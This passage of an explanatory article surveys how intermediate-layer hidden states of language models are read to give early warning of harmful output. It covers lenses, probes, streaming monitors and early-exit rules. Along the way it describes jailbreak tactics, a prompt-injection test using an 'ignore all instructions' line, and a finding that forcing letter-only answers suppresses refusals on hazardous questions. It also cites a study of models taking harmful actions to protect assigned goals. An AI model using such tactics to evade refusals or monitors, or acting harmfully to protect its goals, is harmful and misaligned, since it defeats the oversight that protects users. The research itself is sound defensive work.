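# Early warning of harmful language-model output from intermediate layers

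## What can be read before a model finishes its answer

Early warning of harmful output means detecting a dangerous answer from a language model's intermediate results before the model has finished writing it. A language model writes text piece by piece and computes each piece in a series of steps called layers, each of which produces results that a detector can read. The simplest safety check classifies only the finished answer. That is too late in a chat service that shows words as they are generated. As *NExT-Guard* (2026) points out, a single unsafe word on the screen is already a breach, even if the service withdraws the answer a moment later. Detectors that read intermediate results can act sooner. How much sooner they act and how many harmless answers they stop depend on which results they read and what they try to predict from them.

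### How a model produces a token

A model first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model splits text in its own way. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that vector. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

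A layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling. The attention term, Attn, brings in information from other token positions. The multilayer perceptron, MLP, transforms each position on its own. Follow the sum back to the beginning and the hidden state after layer 22 is the token's starting vector plus everything that 22 layers have added to it. Attention looks only backwards: a position can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, never on later ones. The last token of a prompt is therefore the first place where a hidden state can reflect the whole prompt.

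After the last layer comes the output step. It converts the final hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary, and then converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice of token is. With three possible tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, while a temperature of 2 makes them more even, at 51%, 31% and 19%. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs. The prompt takes less time per token because the model has all its tokens from the start and can process them together.

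A refusal is a response in which the model declines the user's request. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model break its rules. Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation lists jailbreak tactics such as giving the model a persona without restrictions and asking for encoded output.

### Early in depth and early in time

A prediction can be early in two senses. It is early in depth if it comes from a layer before the last, while the model is still computing a single token. It is early in time if it comes before the harmful part of the response.

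A model with 32 layers that writes 50 tokens a second spends 20 milliseconds on each token, or about 0.6 milliseconds per layer if all layers take equally long. An alarm at layer 22 therefore comes ten layers, or about 6 milliseconds, before the token is written. An alarm at the first token of a 500-token answer comes about 10 seconds before the answer ends, which is about 1,600 times as much warning.

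Measuring warning time to the end of the answer overstates it, because the user is concerned with the onset, the first token that makes the response harmful. If the onset is token 120, an alarm at token 1 gives 2.4 seconds of warning. An alarm at token 125 gives none, although stopping there still prevents the last 375 tokens. Real detectors often raise the alarm after the onset. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) built a streaming monitor, a detector that scores a response token by token, for the small open model Qwen3-0.6B. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of safe responses, the monitor's first flag came a median of five tokens after the onset. At over 300 tokens a second on their hardware, that delay is about 15 milliseconds.

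Stopping at layer 22 gains very little while the model is writing its answer. Six milliseconds of warning is enough to block the token, but a service can also block it by waiting for the last layer and checking the token before sending it. Reading the hidden states also takes little time. The monitor in *AERIC* (2026) uses hidden states from the model's ordinary run and needs no extra one. For another detector that reads the writing model's hidden states, Zibakhsh and colleagues measured 1.6% of added time per token, which would be about a third of a millisecond in the example above.

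An early alarm saves more computation while the model is reading the prompt. A long prompt can take a second or more to process, and an alarm at layer 22 of 32 avoids nearly a third of that work and all the work of generating the answer. A model used only as a detector also avoids nearly a third of the work on every text, because it can stop at layer 22 when its final layers aren't needed.

The earliest layers are of little use for detecting harmful prompts. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracked a signal for such prompts through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The signal was close to zero up to about layer 8, climbed through the middle layers and was strong only in the late ones. Reading only part of the prompt also works poorly. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tried to predict from successive prompt positions whether a model would refuse.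 Their predictions were weak over most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end.

A warning can come before harmful text only if hidden states carry information about text the model has not yet written, and they do. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that take hidden states as input, on the states of models that had read the prompt but not yet written anything. The probes predicted better than chance how long the response would be, which animal would appear in a story, and which multiple-choice answer the model would give after explaining itself.

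Dong and colleagues call this planning, but Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define the word more strictly. They require an internal representation that causes the later word and also shapes the text leading up to it. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model plans nothing. In open models of up to 14 billion parameters, Hanna and Ameisen found some planning of the stricter kind over short distances, but little when the models completed rhyming couplets. A detector can give early warning without such planning if the signal it uses correlates reliably with harmful output. But a correlation that holds on the prompts used to build the detector may fail on other kinds of prompts.

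### What the detector predicts

Suppose a user asks for an email that impersonates a bank to steal passwords. The user makes the request part of a story about an assistant that has no rules, and the model refuses. A detector of harmful requests and a detector of jailbreak attempts should both flag this exchange, but a detector of harmful responses should not, because the refusal is harmless. Scoring the request detector by whether the response was harmful would count its correct flag as a false alarm.

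The labels can also differ in other ways. Without the story, the request is still harmful but is no longer a jailbreak. If the user keeps the story but asks for a birthday poem, the prompt has the form of a jailbreak and asks for nothing harmful. The moderation dataset in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) pairs 4,489 harmful and 4,339 benign prompts in jailbreak form with refusals and with compliant answers. It also labels refusal separately from harm. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a helpful answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a harm label cannot distinguish them.

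People find some of these labels harder to judge than others. Three annotators judged each of 1,725 prompt–response pairs for the WildGuard test set. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.72 on whether the response was a refusal, 0.55 on whether the request was harmful, and 0.50 on whether the response was harmful, which is the label that matters most for an output alarm.

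Models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from whether they will refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few formatting tokens later. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests grouped together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the prompt, requests grouped by whether the model would refuse, so harmful requests it was about to accept lay with the harmless ones it accepted. What a probe predicts can therefore depend on which of these tokens it reads. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that models can also detect harm while writing a response, even when they missed it in the request.

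In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to predict, from a model's hidden states just after the first token, whether its finished response would be judged harmful. To get the labels, they let the model finish its responses and had three other models judge them, keeping only the responses on which all three agreed. This gives clean labels but removes the borderline cases that a deployed detector would encounter.

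### When a model is committed

Writers on this subject often say that a model has "committed" to an answer, and they mean different things by it.

Across layers, commitment means that the most likely next token stays the same from some layer onwards. Researchers check this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to intermediate hidden states. Lincroft and colleagues caution that a token that leads at layer 10 may still lose to another by the last layer. Commitment is therefore certain only once the later layers have run.

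A prediction can also settle while the model writes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, gave Qwen3-4B small arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and asked for several lines of working before the verdict. At each token they computed the log-probability that the model would continue with "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". They counted the model as committed once this difference favoured its eventual answer by at least 2 (88% confidence) and did not change sign again before the verdict. On average this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared in the text, or a third to two thirds of a second at 50 tokens a second. The measure tracked the model's eventual answer, whether or not it was correct. It has two drawbacks as an alarm. Whether the difference will change sign again can be known only afterwards,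 and harmful responses do not come in two fixed wordings whose probabilities can be compared.

The next sense is more concrete. The model has sampled a token, which is now part of the text that all later output depends on. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) measured how strongly one token can affect what the model does next. The experimenters inserted a token that stood for either a harmful choice or a refusal, then let the model act through software tools. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful token and about 3% after the refusal.

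Before a model begins its answer, whether it will refuse a harmful prompt can still depend on chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts, each under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, the number that fixes the random draws. On 32% of the prompts, the model's decision to refuse, comply or partly comply changed at least once. The prompt's hidden states are the same in all 20 runs, because sampling begins only after the model has read the prompt. A detector that reads only these states will give the same result every time, so it will be wrong about at least one run for each of the prompts where the decision changed.

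*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) predicted refusals almost perfectly from the last prompt token in seven models, but these were refusals under greedy decoding, which involves no randomness. At a temperature of 2, on prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding, 43% of samples departed from the usual refusal opening within four tokens. About half of those were still refusals, worded differently.

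Commitment is not in itself a sign of danger, because the model may well be committing to a refusal. In tests on harmful prompts for *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), versions of Llama and Gemma committed to a refusal most of the time.

For the user, a harmful passage can't be taken back once it reaches the screen, but the service can first hold text in a buffer while a detector examines it. A buffer of 25 tokens is ample for a monitor that typically flags harmful text five tokens after it begins, and at 50 tokens a second it delays the display by half a second. Operators do not always want to accept this delay. To reduce it, Microsoft announced a filter mode for its Azure OpenAI service that runs while the model writes and returns text without buffering.

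### Counting hits and false alarms

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful, with these results:

| | Harmful responses | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 84 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful responses that the detector flags, here 84 of 100, or 84%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Neither rate gives the share of alarms that are correct, which is 84 of 129 here, or about 65%, and would be lower if harmful responses were rarer.

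Raising the threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so the first means very little without the second. The monitor that Zibakhsh and colleagues built performs much like the one in the table. It detects 83.6% of harmful responses at a threshold that flags 5% of safe ones, and 59.5% at a threshold that flags 1%.

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two harmful responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful response scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Ri and colleagues used the hidden state at the first token to predict whether four models that reason in writing before they answer would end up refusing, and report AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.95. Predictions from the text of that token were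 little better than chance. AUROC summarises performance across every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose, so two detectors with equal values can differ widely at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the easiest figure to misread. In one test by Wang and colleagues, on responses from Qwen3-8B, their hidden-state detector and a classifier that saw the first ten tokens of text both reached 98.94%. On F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, the detector scored 83.06 and the classifier 49.73. If F1 is averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, these are exactly the scores that 94 responses with one harmful response among them would give. In that case, the detector caught the harmful response and flagged one harmless one, while the classifier flagged nothing. One harmful response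 is far too few to estimate a detection rate.

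## Decoding an intermediate layer and finding where predictions settle

A detector first has to turn the whole hidden-state vector into a prediction, because no single number in the vector stands for "Sorry" or "Sure". It can do this with a trained probe or with the model's own output step.

### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 for GPT-2. It needs no training, because it only reuses the output step on an earlier hidden state:

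1. Take the hidden state $h_\ell$ at one token position after layer $\ell$.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size and weights each of its numbers.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix $W_U$. This matrix has one row per token in the vocabulary, and each row yields that token's logit.
4. Turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax, the exponential formula that the model itself uses at the end.

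In symbols,

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell), \qquad q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(z_\ell).$$

Some descriptions, including the one by Barez and colleagues, leave out the normalisation. Without it, the logits have the wrong scale, which has the same effect as using the wrong temperature. Leaving out the normalisation's weights can also change which token ranks first.

Suppose a model has only three words to choose from as it opens its response:

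| | Sure | Sorry | The |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit at a middle layer | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Probability at the middle layer | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Final logit | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Final probability | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

At the middle layer, the most likely next token is "Sorry", but the model writes "Sure". A detector that relied on the middle layer would have predicted a refusal and let the response through.

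The flip is possible because the later layers go on adding to the hidden state. If layer $k$ adds $\Delta_k$, the model's real output comes from

$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell}\Delta_k\Big),$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero. Its result is what the model would predict if every later layer added nothing. As Lincroft and colleagues point out, the error can also run the other way: information that the model relies on later may not show up among the top tokens at all.

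### Why the logit lens misreads some layers and models

The logit lens treats the later layers' contribution as zero, which biases its predictions if those layers add much the same thing at every position. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured this bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, by averaging each token's probability over many positions and comparing the lens's averages with those of the model's final output. At most layers the gap was about 4 to 5 bits, which means roughly that the lens gave the tokens the model uses 16 to 32 times too little probability. By comparison, the gap between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a small and a large model from one family, was 0.0068 bits.

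Layers also encode information differently, and the output matrix fits only the last layer's encoding. In Pythia 12B, two of the numbers in the hidden state are far larger than the others from about layer 4 onward. Even without those two, the statistical pattern of the hidden states drifts steadily with depth and often changes sharply at the last layer.

How much this matters depends on the model. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got nothing interpretable from it before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, the lens's top token was often the one the model had just read. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, traced the same problem in Mamba, a recurrent network, to its use of one matrix for both input and output. An early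 hidden state is still close to the starting vector of the token just read, so that token's row in the matrix matches it best.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. It corrects the hidden state before the output step:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$. The matrix converts the hidden state into the form the output step takes as input, and the vector accounts for what the later layers add on average. Training starts from the plain logit lens and leaves the language model unchanged.

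The training objective is to make the decoded probabilities $q_\ell$ match the model's final probabilities $p$. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_{\ell,i}}$$

For the three-word example this is

$$0.82\ln\frac{0.82}{0.23} + 0.11\ln\frac{0.11}{0.63} + 0.07\ln\frac{0.07}{0.14} \approx 0.80 \text{ nats},$$

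where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A perfect match would give zero. Training lowers the average over millions of positions, but it cannot bring it to zero at an early layer. If layer 25 is where the model brings in a decisive word from earlier in the prompt, no reworking of the hidden state at layer 15 can supply that word.

The lens is trained to match the model's own predictions rather than the true next word, so training does not reward it for picking up facts about the text that the model does not use. Training takes little compute. It runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of layers takes under an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors.

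Belrose and colleagues compared the lenses by perplexity, which measures how well each one predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout. Paulo and colleagues found the same at every layer of the recurrent networks Mamba and RWKV.

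A lens can also keep working after some further training of the model. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from LLaMA. On a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm, it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna. On general text, the divergence from the model's output rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte.

Newer models still need the correction. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained lenses of this kind for eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families. In the two 32-billion-parameter models, the logit lens revealed almost nothing about the model's eventual token until the final phase of the computation, which on average took up the last fifth of the layers. The trained lens already ranked that token first at about 20% of positions after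 layer 1.

That 20% may reflect how common some words are more than any early information about the output. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used tuned lenses to sort early predictions by how common the predicted token is. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions came from the ten most frequent tokens, although those tokens made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer. A lens that predicts "the" or a comma everywhere will often be right, but its predictions give no information about where a response is heading.

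### Reading what the model does not use

A trained lens may predict the model's output correctly from information that the model doesn't use to produce it. Suppose that prompts with a role-playing story usually end in refusals, and that the hidden state at layer 10 records only that there is a story. Later layers identify the request and determine whether the model refuses. A lens trained on such prompts could learn the correlation between stories and refusals, and predict "Sorry" whenever there is a story. It would then wrongly predict a refusal when a story prompt asks for something harmless, such as a birthday poem.

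Belrose and colleagues tested for this by intervening on the hidden states. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the hidden-state directions that most affected the tuned lens. They then erased each direction by fixing it at its average value, and measured how much the model's output changed. Directions that affected the lens more also tended to affect the model more, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that strongly affected the lens but not the model. In Pythia 160M, they checked whether interventions also shifted the lens's and the model's outputs in the same direction. The agreement was better at later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Both Pythia models are very small by current standards.

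Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argued that a tuned lens can exploit features that merely predict what later layers will bring in from other tokens. Their alternative runs the model's remaining layers with attention disabled. From layer $\ell+1$ onwards, they replace each attention output at the last position with a constant vector, chosen to keep the final prediction as close as possible to the model's own. The later multilayer perceptrons run as usual. Since this blocks any further information from earlier tokens, the lens can only use information already present at layer $\ell$.

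On GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, this optimal-ablation lens brought the divergence from the model's output below 0.01 at around layer 35. The tuned lens did not get that low even at the last layer. The new lens also tracked the size and direction of the effects of interventions better at every layer. This is good evidence that a tuned lens misses usable information and partly relies on the wrong features, although the comparison covers only the GPT-2 family. The new lens's drawback for early warning is that it has to run the perceptrons of all the later layers, which do most of those layers' arithmetic.

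Even a faithful lens can disagree with the model's output. When the examples in a prompt carry wrong labels, a middle layer can give the right answer before later layers shift to match the examples. In three small models, Belrose and colleagues found that accuracy under such prompts peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 at an early layer and dropped to chance by the last. Li and Janson used GPT-2-XL to classify Wikipedia articles by topic, again with wrongly labelled examples. The best layer was more accurate than the output by 19.2 percentage points with the tuned lens and by 28.8 with their own lens. The more accurate middle layer would therefore mislead an alarm that has to forecast the output.

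### A first test as an alarm

Belrose and colleagues also tried using the tuned lens to detect prompt injection, which is text planted in a prompt to override the user's instructions. They gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added line telling it to ignore all instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability of every answer option at every layer. An outlier detector trained only on normal prompts then scored how unusual this sequence of log-probabilities was.

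Their baseline decoded no words at all. It measured how far the hidden state at the middle layer lay from those of normal prompts. The AUROCs below use the same outlier method, local outlier factor, for both lenses:

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Hidden-state distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
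| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens usually beats the logit lens, but it beats the plain distance on only one task. Its perfect scores come from tasks where the attack worked best. On BoolQ, the injected line cut the model's accuracy from 67% to zero. On SciQ, the model still answered 63% of the questions correctly, and detection was poor. All the attacks used one template, and an unusual prompt is not necessarily harmful. The result shows that a prediction's path through the layers can provide a warning, but it gives little reason to decode words to get that warning.

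### What decoding costs

The output matrix is large. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, lists the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B: 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, 32 layers and 8.0 billion parameters. Multiplying a hidden state by the output matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per entry, so decoding one layer at one position takes

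$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 128{,}256 \approx 1.05 \text{ billion operations}.$$

An ordinary run of the model takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion per token. Decoding eight layers adds 8.4 billion, about half a run, and decoding all 31 intermediate layers adds about two full runs. The tuned lens's correction adds about 34 million operations per layer, 3% of what decoding the layer takes, and its matrix for each layer adds 17 million parameters to memory.

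A detector that follows only a few words can avoid most of this computation. Comparing "Sure" with "Sorry" takes two rows of the output matrix and 16,384 operations. The difference between their logits gives the ratio of their probabilities. In the example's middle layer the difference is 1.0, so "Sorry" is $e^{1.0}$, or 2.7, times as likely as "Sure". The difference doesn't give the probabilities themselves, because the softmax sums over the whole vocabulary. A probe that takes a single weighted sum of the hidden state uses 8,192 operations, the same as one row.

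Operation counts can overstate the delay from decoding. When a model generates text for one user at a time, it spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, and one fetch of the output matrix could be used to decode all eight layers. But the program would then have to wait for the eighth hidden state before decoding the first, which would lose most of the advance warning.

### Where the next token settles

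With a lens in hand, one can look for the layer at which the prediction stops changing. If $\hat v_\ell$ is the top token after layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the last layer, the settling depth is

$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : \hat v_k = \hat v_L \text{ for every } k \ge \ell\}.$$

If the top tokens after layers 1 to 6 are "The", "Sorry", "Sure", "Sorry", "Sure" and "Sure", the prediction settles at layer 5. "Sure" also leads at layer 3, but "Sorry" replaces it at layer 4.

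Hu measured settling depth with the logit lens while six open models generated text freely from nine prompts. In five of the six, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, OpenAI's open reasoning model. Hu also estimated the savings from a perfect early exit, which would stop computing each token at the layer where it settles. In the five models other than gpt-oss-20B, the layers above the average settling depth held only 7% to 24% of the parameters.

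Llama was the only model in the set without any training as an assistant, and in one run of 2,048 tokens it fell into a loop and used only 45 distinct tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, which may well be why so many of Llama's predictions settled early and its figure was lower. The high figures may also be misleading, because a lens that misreads the middle layers makes predictions look as if they settle late.

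The choice of lens can reverse a result. In another test, Belrose and colleagues expected Pythia 12B's predictions to settle at deeper layers for examples it had taken longer to learn in training. On QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, the rank correlation between learning time and settling depth was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

Using tuned lenses, Gupta and colleagues found that the number of layers needed to predict a token depends on the type of token. Punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of" reached the top ranks in early layers, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached them later. When a model recalled a fact that took several tokens to write, such as "New York City", the first token needed the most layers. This makes early warning harder, because the words that make a response dangerous are mostly nouns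 and verbs.

Late settling alone is a weak warning sign. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) compared settling depth with wrong answers in five models. Wrong answers tended to settle later (97% of the correlations were positive), but the relationship was usually weak (80% of the correlations were below 0.3).

### Answer letters settle abruptly

The clearest cases of settling come from multiple-choice questions. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four chat models of 2 to 8 billion parameters 100 four-option questions from each of four datasets. The models had to answer immediately with a letter. They used the logit lens to rank the four letters at each layer. The "hard decision layer" is the layer where the average rank of the model's final answer improves the most.

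In Qwen3-4B, decoded accuracy jumped at layer 25 of 36 on all four datasets. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it was 0.26 before that layer, about what guessing would give, and 0.87 from there on. The average rank of the model's eventual choice went from 2.42 to 1.01. In Llama-3.1-8B, the jump was less decisive and came at layer 18 of 32 on three datasets and at layer 23 on the hardest. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.63 and then to 0.80 at the last layer, so a detector that stopped at layer 18 would often have read the wrong answer letter.

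Some layer must show the largest improvement in any model, so the size of the jump and how little it moves are more informative than its existence. The jump stayed at the same layer when the number of options changed, and fine-tuning moved it in only one of eight comparisons. Changing the option labels had a larger effect. When the options were numbered i to iv, Qwen reached only 0.57 at layer 25 and rose to 0.77 over the remaining layers.

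Gupta and colleagues found a related pattern in older models, where the first half of the layers narrowed the prediction to the valid options and the second half settled on one of them. To check this without a lens, they copied hidden states from a sentiment question into a run on a letter question. The model still answered with a letter when they swapped the states at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they swapped them at a later one.

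Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also ran a preliminary test on open-ended text, decoding every layer at the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th token as the models solved maths word problems. In Qwen the top token again tended to stabilise around layer 25, but less sharply, and the next-ranked tokens showed no clear pattern. This is weak evidence for a general decision layer, and the decoded tokens were ordinary steps of arithmetic.

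### Refusals build up slowly

A more relevant comparison is between two formats of the same dangerous question. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question twice, once with its four options and once as an open question. They trained a separate tuned lens for each format.

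| | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Qwen3-8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, multiple choice | layers 15–18 | layers 22–25 |
| Refusal token, open question | layers 11–25 | layers 16–35 |

These windows are the layers over which each token's probability rose. For the letter, they end at or near the hard decision layers that the logit lens gave for Llama and the smaller Qwen. Because the two lenses agree, the jump is unlikely to be an artefact of either. The probability of refusal instead climbed gradually over 15 to 20 layers, and rose further on questions the model usually refused than on those it never refused.

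This build-up did not happen in the multiple-choice format. The refusal token's probability stayed near zero at every layer, and the models chose letters even for questions that they usually refused when asked openly. The main cause was the instruction to reply with only a letter. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, adding that instruction cut the refusal token's probability from about 0.5 to 0.05.

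To find the parts of the model responsible, Epifantsev and colleagues then switched off the ten attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) that contributed most to Llama's answer letters. The correct letter's probability fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the refusal token's probability rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads did almost nothing. Choosing a letter seems to compete with refusing, but the effect was modest and did not appear in Qwen.

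The lens tracks refusal by a single opening token, such as the "I" of "I can't". In Llama, 99.5% of refusals to the open questions began with "I", as did 1.7% of the other responses. About a tenth of all responses were refusals, so an opening "I" meant a refusal about 87% of the time. Refusals made up little more than 1% of Qwen's responses. Because they were so rare, an opening "I" or "As" meant a refusal only about 60% of the time, even though few other responses began that way.

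### Reasoning models settle late in depth and early in time

The pattern differs again in models that reason in writing before they answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) decoded nine models at each step of their written reasoning and tracked the probability of the correct final answer. This probability was close to chance in the early layers and often rose steeply near the last ones. In 12 of 14 test configurations with Llama-3.1-8B, more than 80% of the rise came in the last 13% of the layers, or about four of 32.

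The late rise was stronger in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 than in the Qwen2.5 model of the same size and design. The difference was much smaller at 7 billion parameters. On competition maths, the larger reasoning model gave the answer 65,600 times as much probability at the last layer as at the first. Such a large ratio can come from a very small starting probability. If the first layer spread its probability evenly over the model's vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, the final probability would be 0.43. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, the ratio was below 1.

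Llama's answer thus appears to settle at layer 18 in one study and in the last four layers in another. The results may differ largely because the studies used different measures. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal ranked four letters against each other, whereas Li and colleagues measured one answer's share of the probability across the whole vocabulary. At layer 18, an answer can rank above the other three while a line break or the word "The" is still more likely than any of them.

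Although these models' predictions settled in late layers, the models still settled on answers early in their written reasoning. Li and colleagues counted a model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3. At each step, they compared whether the model had committed with whether its written reasoning had stated the answer, and the two agreed on only 62% of steps. Most of the mismatches were steps at which the probability hardly changed while the model kept writing. Cutting the reasoning short at such steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at random steps, so much of that text did not help the model reach its answer.

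An early step of the reasoning can therefore give far more warning than an early layer. But Li and colleagues knew which answer to look for, and that information isn't available when monitoring for harmful responses.

### From answer letters to harmful content

An answer letter is unusually easy for a model to settle on because it is one token long, the prompt lists all the candidates, and the letter is the whole answer. Harmful content, by contrast, can be worded in countless ways and runs over many tokens, any one of which may be harmless by itself.

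Two responses to a question about which cleaning products form a toxic gas might begin "To avoid making this gas, never mix…" and "To make this gas, mix…". The first token is the same, so a lens could show it settling at layer 20 in both cases without distinguishing the two responses. This overlap is realistic, since 31% of Llama's non-refusing responses to open WMDP questions began with "The" and 28% with "To". When the lens reaches the words that differ, only a few milliseconds of warning remain.

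The format can also change the outcome, because an instruction to reply with a letter can suppress a refusal. A layer chosen on multiple-choice questions therefore comes from a setting in which the model behaves less safely than it does in conversation. Llama's letters settle at layer 18, but its refusals on open questions build up until layer 25, so an operator who stopped at layer 18 would read those refusals before they had fully formed.

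Middle layers may still contain information about harm. Probes by Dong and colleagues predicted features of a whole response before its first token, and decoding only the next token would miss these features. Some detectors compute a harm score from many decoded words, while others train directly on the label "harmful" without decoding words. For both kinds, the useful settling depth is the layer after which the verdict on the response stops changing. Operators have to measure this depth on open-ended responses, both harmful and harmless.

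## When an intermediate prediction can be trusted

A system that acts at layer 18 has to decide before it can check whether later layers would change the prediction. Engineers have studied this decision mainly to make models faster through early exit, which outputs an intermediate layer's prediction and skips the remaining layers. Their research has produced rules for when to stop and statistical methods for limiting the resulting errors, and an alarm could use both.

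### The exit rule

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, set out a rule that later studies have kept. After each layer $\ell$, the system computes a confidence score $c_\ell$ between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. It exits at the first layer that reaches the threshold:

$$e = \min\{\ell : c_\ell \ge \lambda\}.$$

If no layer reaches it, the model runs to the end. Their method, CALM, comes with three ways to compute the score:

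- The gap between the two highest token probabilities at that layer.
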